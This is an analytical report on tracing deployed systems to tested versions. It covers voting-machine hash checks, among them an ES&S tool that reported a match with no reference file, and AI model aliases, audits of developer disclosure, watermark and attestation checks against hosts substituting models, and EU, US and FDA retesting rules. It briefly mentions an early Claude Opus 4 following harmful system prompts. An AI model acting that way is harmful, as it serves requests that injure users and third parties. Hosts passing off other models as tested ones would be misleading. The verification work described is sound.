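The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) also relies on reports. According to a list of revisions in the EAC's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), makers must report malfunctions within 15 business days, and the next version of the manual would cut this to two days. Election officials may also report anomalies, but not anonymously. The EAC passes a report on to other jurisdictions only if other people present confirmed it and the state's chief election official verified it. These conditions keep out rumours, but also exclude faults that only one poll worker saw.

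Local officials do most of the checking. They can hash the software on each machine, and before an election they run "logic and accuracy" tests, in which they scan ballots with known totals and compare the machine's count with those totals. The Texas Secretary of State's *Report of Examination of Dallas County Voting Systems* describes how the state did both when it examined the county's equipment.

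Hashing a few machines is enough to discover that a whole county has received the wrong version, but it is unlikely to find a single altered machine. If somebody has tampered with one of a county's 1,000 machines, officials who hash 59 chosen at random have a 5.9% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, they would have to hash 950. Software can be copied exactly, but a technician installs it on each machine separately, so an individual machine can receive the wrong files.

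### A certified scanner with an uncertified modem

Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US voting machine company, makes the DS200, a ballot scanner for polling places. Some states let officials use a modem to send unofficial results from the scanner after the polls close. Free Speech For People (2020), an election integrity group, complained in January 2020 that ES&S had withdrawn the modem version from federal certification but still offered the modem as an option.

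The Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2020) reviewed ES&S's marketing material and published its findings with the company's replies. Several documents called the DS200 "fully certified and compliant with EAC guidelines" while listing a modem as optional, which the EAC ruled a misrepresentation. It gave ES&S 15 days to correct the material and notify customers, and warned that it could otherwise begin to decertify the system. ES&S replied that it had never meant to imply that the modem was certified and had told the states concerned that it wasn't. The company revised the material and asked customers to remove the EAC certification stickers from scanners with modems.

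ES&S refused to withdraw another claim, that all its vote-counting systems go through federal testing. The EAC objected that some state-approved versions had not. ES&S argued that each modem version was built on a certified system. The testing of that system is reasonable evidence that the scanner counts correctly, but it doesn't cover what a modem adds, including a new route for an attacker.

Using the modem was not necessarily illegal. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Questions About Electronic Voting Equipment Certification* explains that state law doesn't require federal certification, and calls the claim that Wisconsin unlawfully approved modem-capable equipment baseless. The commission acknowledges in its record of one ES&S system that the modem components do not meet federal standards. Other makers have offered similar additions. For example, the laboratory Pro V&V (2025) tested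 modem transmission for a Dominion system as a state-level feature outside the certified configuration.

A hash check might not have warned a buyer that the modem version lacked federal certification. ES&S made that version a separate release, so its files should differ from the federally certified ones. But an official would normally compare a machine's hashes with those of the release the state had approved, and they would match. The match would show which release was on the scanner, but not whether the EAC had certified it.

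### A match with nothing to compare

Texas law requires officials to check the software on voting machines by hash. In August 2020 a state examiner tested the ES&S tool for this check and reported the results in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020). According to *Voting's Hash Problem* (Zetter, 2021), an official exports the machine's software to one USB drive and puts the trusted hashes and three scripts (small programs) on another. On a separate computer, one script hashes the exported software, another compares the results with the trusted hashes, and the last reports whether they match.

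Mechler forgot to copy the trusted hashes. The comparison script printed an error because it had no file to compare, but the reporting script, which ES&S had written, showed a match. The same thing happened with every ES&S model he tried. An official who made the same mistake would have concluded that unchecked software was genuine.

The simplest test of such a tool is to give it a wrong file, then no file, and check that it reports an error each time. Zetter found no indication that federal laboratories did more than confirm that the maker had submitted a tool. Congress's audit agency advised the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2008 to set up tests for these tools, and reported four years later that the EAC had no plans to do so. The current manual does require laboratories to test them. A draft of the next version, the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1*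 (2024), would also require the laboratory to produce the list of trusted hashes, and tools to obtain hashes without using the voting machine's own software. Otherwise, altered software could supply clean copies of the files, somewhat as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions during laboratory tests.

### Thousands of mismatches that ES&S expected

Texas examiners also found that some genuine ES&S installations failed the check. ES&S had two ways to update its ExpressVote touchscreens. A full installation matched the certified files, but a faster update from a USB stick left in place an old image file that showed a copyright date when the machine started. The file's hash differed from the certified one, and ES&S told officials to count the difference as a match.

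According to WhoWhatWhy's *Election Assistance Commission Investigated ES&S Voting Systems*, Mechler objected that an insider would now know exactly which file nobody was inspecting. The state's legal director for elections added that a county couldn't tell the expected mismatch from a malicious one. The EAC opened an inquiry about 40 days before the 2020 election. It reported that about 12,000 machines in 16 other states and Washington, D.C. were or might have been affected. According to a draft EAC letter, both federal laboratories concerned denied reviewing the USB method during certification.

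Two laboratories then analysed the method for 19 versions of the ExpressVote, and in October the EAC approved it as a de minimis change. WhoWhatWhy notes that none of this proves fraud. One laboratory's report included an instruction to compare the old image with its own list of known hashes and reinstall everything if it didn't match. This check closes the gap because a tampered image would fail it. The EAC forwarded the report to the states, but its covering email didn't mention the instruction.

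Texas officials and ES&S also disagreed about who had been running the checks. Emails from ES&S indicated that its own technicians sometimes did, but the company told Zetter that this was always the counties' job. Texas officials thought a check by the technician who had installed the software would do little to keep the company honest. The state certified the system in January 2021 anyway. Watson, another examiner, had recommended certification but insisted that the validation program "must be improved". Texas was still training county officials in hash validation in August 2026, and the agenda of the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026) included what to do when a check fails.

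### What a matching hash proves

If the tool works and officials obtain both hashes reliably, a match proves only that the files checked are identical to the reference files.

| Question that a match leaves open | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the machine have the right settings for this election? | Scan test ballots with known totals |
| Has anyone added or replaced hardware? | Open the machine and compare it with photographs of the certified one |
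| Did the reference files come from the certified version? | Get the hashes from the laboratory or the EAC, not the maker |
| Does the certified software have a fault? | Test it under new conditions |

A hash mismatch shows only that the software differs from the certified version. A harmless image file and a program that miscounts votes would both cause a mismatch, so someone has to find out which file changed and what it does.

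### The same check on an AI service

An outside inspector can't copy an AI provider's files to a USB drive. The provider would have to compute the hash and report it, which is the arrangement Texas rejected for ES&S. A hash that an AI host publishes is useful only with evidence that its servers run the hashed file. An auditor with access could use its own tool to copy files from randomly chosen servers and check them against its own list of trusted hashes. The auditor would have to return often, because a provider can replace files in minutes.

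The auditor would also have to decide what to hash. A hash of Claude's weights alone would have matched throughout the faults of August 2025. A single hash of the weights, serving software, system prompt, filters and routing rules would have changed with every routine adjustment, most of them presumably harmless. A dated log with a separate hash for each part would be more useful, because Anthropic could have used it to see which parts had changed on 29 August, when complaints jumped.

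Some text differs on purpose, such as a system prompt into which the provider inserts the date and the user's name. The hash of the finished prompt will almost never match. Leaving those parts out of the hash would create the problem that Mechler saw with the image file. Listing every acceptable version worked for an image with a few known versions, but is impossible for text that differs for every user. The provider could instead hash the template and the program that fills it in, and the auditor could test that program separately.

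The EAC's approval procedure would be slow for an AI service, though perhaps not very expensive. If a provider changed its system prompt every week and a laboratory spent the full 100 hours on each change, it would need 5,200 hours a year, or about three full-time reviewers. But each change would take one reviewer two and a half weeks, and some changes fix faults that are already harming users. The EAC's emergency waiver, which allows a change to be used before it is tested, would suit those fixes better.

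Minor changes are harder to identify in a prompt than in a voting machine's software. A laboratory can read the machine's code and establish that a startup image doesn't affect how votes are counted. A language model processes its whole prompt together, so a reviewer can't point to a line and show that it doesn't affect the rest of the model's behaviour. A reviewer who had only read Anthropic's limits on the length of Claude's answers would probably have called them minor.

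## Can a served AI model be traced to the one that was tested?

To connect a hosted AI model with its test results, a customer who can't hash the server's files needs a safety report that names one exact snapshot and a way to confirm that this snapshot produced the answers. Two audits in 2026 looked for companies that offer both and found none.

### Nine developers, seven hosts

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that develop models and sell access to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts. Their scorecard has 29 questions on matters such as version names, change logs and safety reports, plus four questions for hosts only. Most answers score 0 or 1 point, and a few, such as the number of days' notice before a model's retirement, score up to 3. The developers averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

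The totals mix important properties with minor ones, so the individual answers are more informative.

| Property | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that always refers to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind a safety report | 1, in part |
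| Lets an outsider verify that the served model is the one in the report | 0 |

Anthropic partly succeeds in tracing its released model to the one it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, like the one for Opus 4.6, covers the final released snapshot, except in its evaluations of some dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which dated snapshot the scores belong to. If an auditor repeated the tests through the API and got worse results, OpenAI might have changed the model since the tests, or the auditor might have tested a different snapshot. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

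One person assigned all the scores, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them. When every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched again for a counterexample, which makes the zeros more credible. But a zero means only that outsiders can't see the link between the served model and the tested one. The developer may still have excellent internal records and may show them to a regulator.

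The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It checked the public documents of seven developers and six hosts for three things: a versioned name for the evaluated model, an identifier for the served version that customers can see through the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier safety claims. None of the 13 companies provided all three.

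The ICML paper also reports four small experiments on live services:

- One looked at answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would miss.
- One compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints.
- One compared answers in different languages from a single deployment.
- One repeated prompts for 30 days with random word choice switched off.

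These experiments could detect differences in behaviour but not identify their cause. Two hosts of DeepSeek V3 might differ because of quantization, a faulty chat template or a filter, or because they run different releases of V3. A change over 30 days might come from a new snapshot, or only from rounding differences that arise when servers group requests differently. Differences between languages can occur within one unchanged model, so they are a reason to test in more languages, whatever developers disclose about versions.

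### Ten releases of deepseek-chat

The simplest way for a test result to lose its connection to a model is through an alias, a name that stays the same when the model behind it changes. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), a customer who wrote a program for deepseek-chat in May 2024 and never changed it would have used all ten releases by December 2025. One of them, V3.1-Terminus, lasted a week. When DeepSeek replaced the original V3 in March 2025, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 39.6 to 59.4, but customers still used the same name to call the model.

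In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at a new model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. DeepSeek also redirects its newer names. Since 10 September, for instance, it has sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, because it has retired V4-Flash.

DeepSeek announced these updates. The name "deepseek-chat" alone doesn't identify the release, but anyone who also saved the date of each answer can use the log to work out which release probably produced it. Aliases also benefit customers, who receive improvements without having to change their programs.

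General Motors (GM) had a similar problem with a physical part. It had fitted small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt with an ignition switch that turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. In April 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. According to Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated for GM's board in 2014, this confused the company's own engineers. They noticed that airbags were failing in older cars but not in later ones, and could not blame the switch because the records listed the same one for every car. An engineer working for a victim's family eventually compared switches from different years and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014, almost eight years after the redesign.

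Because the new switch was an improvement, anyone who tested a recent one would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed complaints about the older ones. An AI developer that quietly fixes a fault in the model behind an alias creates the same risk, because a tester who tries to reproduce last month's complaint will get a good answer.

### Dated names can also be unreliable

A dated model name should solve this problem, since it is supposed to refer permanently to one snapshot. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested the model served under one such name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later. Each year, Facchini sent 5,400 requests asking the model to decide how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's gender, origin and university varied. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years.

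Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than others in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names over white Americans fell from 0.30 to zero. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the years by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). No single effect did so under the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of requests, as the sample.

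This is moderate evidence that something changed while the model's name stayed the same. Facchini's 2025 records don't include the version that OpenAI's servers reported, and a single repeat after five weeks, which found no detectable change, isn't enough to measure the normal variation between runs. The cause is also unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's output, so the weights may well have stayed the same.

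*the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two routes to Google's Gemini that reported the same dated version but behaved differently. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

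*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines when a model's name is stable. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration a customer reaches by using the name *i* in context *c*, which includes the date, region and account type. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A name can be stable for a week but not for a year, or in Europe but not worldwide. A safety result carries over to later users only if the name is stable over all the contexts in which people rely on the result.

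They applied this definition to OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code that the API returns to identify the configuration that produced an answer. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, none of the names, including the dated ones, was stable enough to serve as a reliable reference. A new fingerprint may reflect routine maintenance, so it doesn't imply that the answers are worse or even different. But a customer who sees one has no public record of what changed.

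### Terms of service that restrict outside tests

Outsiders who can't trace a served model back to its tests could test it again themselves, but the terms of service may not allow it. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine developers. Although Cohere has the highest percentage score on the scorecard, it forbids using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses that restrict customers from using their models to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses because a company could interpret them broadly enough to cover benchmarking.

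That is a broad reading, since a university that audits a model for bias isn't building a competitor. Abraham and Bucknall's example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. Still, a researcher whose work depends on API access might not want to risk losing it.

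Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith tests for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. The notice should come after the test, because a developer that knew in advance could prepare for it.

### Ways to show which model ran

Several measures could link a served model to its test results. They differ mainly in how much the customer must still take on trust.

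| Measure | What it can establish | Main cost | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Which version the developer says it serves | Keeping old models running | Common, with exceptions for infrastructure and filters |
| Disclosed precision | How far the host says it has quantized the model | Very little | One of seven hosts, Together AI |
| Content hash | Which exact files the customer asked for | Storing old versions | One of seven hosts, Replicate |
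| Watermarked summary | Which model family and size probably wrote a summary | Extra training for each model, and a trusted auditor | Research |
| Hardware attestation | Which files a server loaded | Suitable chips, and software that outsiders can check | In use at Apple, but Abraham and Bucknall found no public check at the nine developers |
| Cryptographic proof | Which weights produced an answer | A great deal of computing | Research |

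Dated snapshots are useful only while the developer keeps them available. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of five developers and one host, and found that none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. Companies' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for a model in Facchini's study. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an employer can hold a valid audit of a model that has since been retired.

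Together AI shows that hosts can disclose precision, but a correct label may not be enough. *KBF* (2026) describes a method for auditing model APIs. Its detailed comparison flagged one host's DeepSeek-V3.2, even though the host declared it as 8-bit and its overall error rate was close enough to the reference to pass the ordinary test.

Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can request the same files later, which no other company in Abraham and Bucknall's sample allows. But as with voting machines, a hash reported by the operator is not evidence of what the machine ran.

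Watermarking provides some evidence from the text itself. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use the short summaries of reasoning that some services show next to an answer. Before the service launches, an auditor secretly assigns each model a set of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. Later the auditor takes a summary and calculates

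*z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *C* is the number of tokens from the secret set, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of that number in genuine summaries of the same length. A very low *z* suggests that a different model wrote the summary.

The auditor needs no access to the servers after the set-up. But the test would not detect a company that used the genuine model to write the summaries and a cheaper one to write the answers. Zhang and colleagues also define a model by its family and size, so the method is better suited to catching a host that substitutes a small model for a large one. It isn't designed to distinguish the tested snapshot from a later one.

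Hardware attestation uses a secret key inside the processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with this key. A customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with a published one. This covers the model's weights only if the approved software also hashes them and refuses to load any others. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected part of the machine. Otherwise, a company could show the customer one server and answer from another.

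In rough terms, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, has an iPhone send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. The method would be harder for Anthropic to use because it runs Claude on three kinds of chip with different software. The customer must also trust the chip maker, and trust the chip to withstand physical attack by a company that keeps it in its own building.

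With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. The company publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, then proves mathematically that those weights turned a given prompt into a given output, without revealing the weights. But in 2024 the research system zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for every message in a chat.

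An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The company would first have to record all its answers, so that it couldn't swap models after learning which answers the auditor had picked. If 59 sampled answers all came with valid proofs, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the committed weights had produced more than 95% of all the answers. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 15 hours.

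Neither method would have caught every fault in Claude. The caching bug of March 2026 was in Claude Code, outside the servers, so a proof about the servers or the weights would have remained valid while the bug was present.

### Secrecy, security and constant updates

Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist stricter disclosure because it costs money, exposes them to more audits and limits their freedom to make changes. Developers also have stronger arguments against it than these.

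Trade secrecy is a weak objection to publishing a hash of the weights, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. A system prompt is short enough that a competitor could guess it and check the guess against its hash, but the developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string before hashing. A dated log would still show competitors how often the developer changes each part of its service. Secrecy is a stronger objection to letting outsiders inspect prompts, routing and request records, which also contain customers' private data. Zhang and colleagues cite privacy, safety and proprietary limits as reasons why outside auditors may not get full access to a company's servers. Voting machine makers face a similar difficulty, and their source code goes to a laboratory and a federal agency.

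Publicly announcing a filter change can create a security risk, because attackers learn when to try again. A customer's right to an unchanged service could also keep a known weakness in place. According to Facchini, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Customers with a right to the exact earlier configuration could have insisted on the old filter. Developers could avoid this by keeping the weights behind a dated name unchanged while remaining free to replace filters, as long as they immediately log each filter's date and hash. They could explain the change later, or only to a regulator.

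The objection from frequent updates is harder to answer. Ristea and Mavroudis regard most changes behind a model's name as normal maintenance, and nobody could repeat a full safety evaluation after each one. But recording a change takes much less work than retesting after it, and the record is useful whatever rule decides which changes need new tests. Researchers can also protect their own results. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper, asks the conference to require a small set of repeatable checks with any paper whose main claims rely on a hosted model. Readers could then rerun the checks to see whether the model still behaves as it did. Inexpensive statistical monitoring, such as the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, could check for changes between publications.

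Even a complete record might not be enough for a model that keeps learning while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes training and deployment merging into a continuous process. A developer could save and hash a snapshot every hour, but the model in use would have changed by the time each snapshot was tested.

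Facchini suggests testing a whole class of models for shared properties. The preference for founders from elite universities appeared in all 16 runs across five developers, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. A regulator could therefore rely on the direction of the bias but not on its size. The approach also can't find a fault specific to one snapshot, such as the early Claude Opus 4's willingness to follow harmful system prompts.

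## Rules on when a changed AI system must be tested again

Recording every change takes little effort, but somebody still has to decide which changes require new tests. The most detailed rules on this cover AI in medical devices, where the US FDA can approve a planned change, and the tests for it, before the manufacturer makes it.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a device maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its model every few months might have to apply each time. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. The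 FDA's current guidance on these plans, which is not binding, is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether every device will get it or only those at certain hospitals.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
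- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol control the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting input from more camera or scanner models, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the limits.

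| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care | Retraining reduces false alarms, and the alarm still detects nearly as many emergencies | The retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, and the maker wants to advertise this |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or the maker sells it to patients |
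| Adviser on ventilator settings | The maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition | The maker does the same retraining but checks it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

In the ventilator example, the maker lost the exemption because it could not follow the agreed test, even though the plan listed the change. A maker that releases a significant change in breach of its plan is generally selling an illegal device, and the FDA can have the devices seized.

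Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024, is one device with such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that resembles many other lung diseases. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to version 1 if those details are missing.

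The developers, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, ran both versions on the same 300 patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). The plan required version 2 to meet the original performance targets and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to 9.1) |
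| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to 3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. This doesn't show that version 2 is better. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

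The margin is open to question. A version that identified 31% of patients with the disease would be only 10 percentage points worse than version 1, yet it would miss about a quarter of the patients version 1 found. The developers based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. A smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and therefore a larger margin, even though the loss would be just as harmful to patients.

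The choice of comparison was sounder. The developers compared version 2 with the version the FDA had authorised, so losses of up to 10 points per update cannot add up over a series of updates. Similarly, when a maker seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, the FDA requires the maker to compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under a plan.

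Change plans work only for changes that a maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on a proposal to add such plans to EU medical device law, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee changes. The FDA also recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. That is practical for software that reads one kind of scan. A chatbot developer planning another month of training could describe the data and method, but would struggle to list everything the model might do differently afterwards.

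### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and many AI medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that may affect its compliance or a change in its intended purpose.

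Under the EU AI Act, changes that result from a system's continued learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write only "monthly retraining on new patient data", or it might add the data sources, tests and pass marks that the FDA expects. An assessor could hold the provider to those details but could hardly find a breach of the one-line description.

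Khan and Saeed propose treating retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the system's technical documentation. They apply this to a hypothetical service that ranks patients by urgency and runs on another company's general-purpose model. The other company retrains its model, and the service begins to rank patients differently although its provider has changed nothing. On their reading, the provider must test the service again, inform the body that assessed it, and return to the last validated version in the meantime.

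The provider can do this only if it learns of the change and can still get the old model, which an alias does not guarantee. Khan and Saeed recommend a contract that requires the model's developer to announce changes. The contract would also need to require the developer to keep the old snapshot available for as long as a new assessment takes.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

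| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market on those dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the compliance company Modulos. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to sell early and then avoid making significant changes, or avoid describing them as significant. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could escape the rules for years if its provider makes only small updates, even if they add up to a large change.

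### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies such a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Few modifications come close to the threshold. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A company with 1,000 GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete about 10²⁴ operations in a month. It would need nearly 10,000 GPUs to reach the threshold in that time.

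Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Abraham and Bucknall observe that the computation threshold also mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's development.

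The 2025 Code of Practice gives more detailed requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Those that sign must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must describe the versions on the market, explain how their risks and safeguards differ, and justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

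The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and letting the model use more computation to answer. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If it discovers that the justification no longer holds for some other reason, it must update the report within a reasonable time.

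The deadline therefore depends on whether the developer intended the change, which also separates design change from production variation. The requirement to assess deliberate changes before release is stronger than the carmakers' duty under UN Regulation 156, because it requires more than judging whether the old results still apply. But the developer decides whether a change is material, and the Code sets no numerical threshold.

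The Code also limits how long small changes can build up between reports. A signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as for a model whose capabilities and risks have not changed. A developer that released a minor update every week could release about 26 before the next regular report.

### California and the developers' own rules

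California's *SB 53*, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

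Most of the required contents are basic details, which Mayer Brown (2025) lists as the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold given by ZwillGen, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore requires these large developers to disclose what they have assessed after a substantial modification, but it does not prescribe which tests to repeat.

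SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the state must review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year. Each large developer in effect sets its own threshold, although it can face a penalty for breaking its framework.

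Developers' frameworks had rules on retesting before SB 53 took effect. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that the company plans to release and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.

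Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computation with improvements in training methods. To cover the combined effect of small changes, it also required a full assessment when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much these improvements added. Version 3, published in February 2026, centres on risk reports that appear every three to six months.

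Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Cohere) documented substantial new safety evaluations for major releases. Changes to a model that keeps its old name get much less attention. Only four of the nine described changes in the behaviour of individual versions, and two flagged changes relevant to safety.

### Three triggers in place of "material"

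Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing words such as "material" and "substantial" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
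| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts that differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, search sources, routing, tools, computation per answer, or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Record the change in a log within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a developer knows when it has edited a system prompt. Voting machine makers need approval even for de minimis changes, but an AI developer would only have to record a small change and could release it immediately.

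A capability trigger needs more care because it depends on a test score. Abraham and Bucknall suggest numerical thresholds but do not settle on values. Suppose a regulator sets one at 2 percentage points on a benchmark for programming agents. With the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two single runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, so a developer would often have to repeat its full evaluation for no reason. Averaging four runs of each version would reduce the false alarm rate to about 6%.

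The developer also has to test a changed model to find out whether it has gained a dangerous capability, so a smaller evaluation determines whether a full one is required. This can work if the smaller evaluation is automated and runs after every change. But it can miss a capability that only experts would draw out, and then the developer doesn't run the full evaluation.

### A new prompt, a quantized version and a month of training

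The rules differ most clearly when applied to the same changes. In the table, "new assessment" means a new conformity assessment.

| Rule | New system prompt | Quantized version | Further month of training |
|---|---|---|---|
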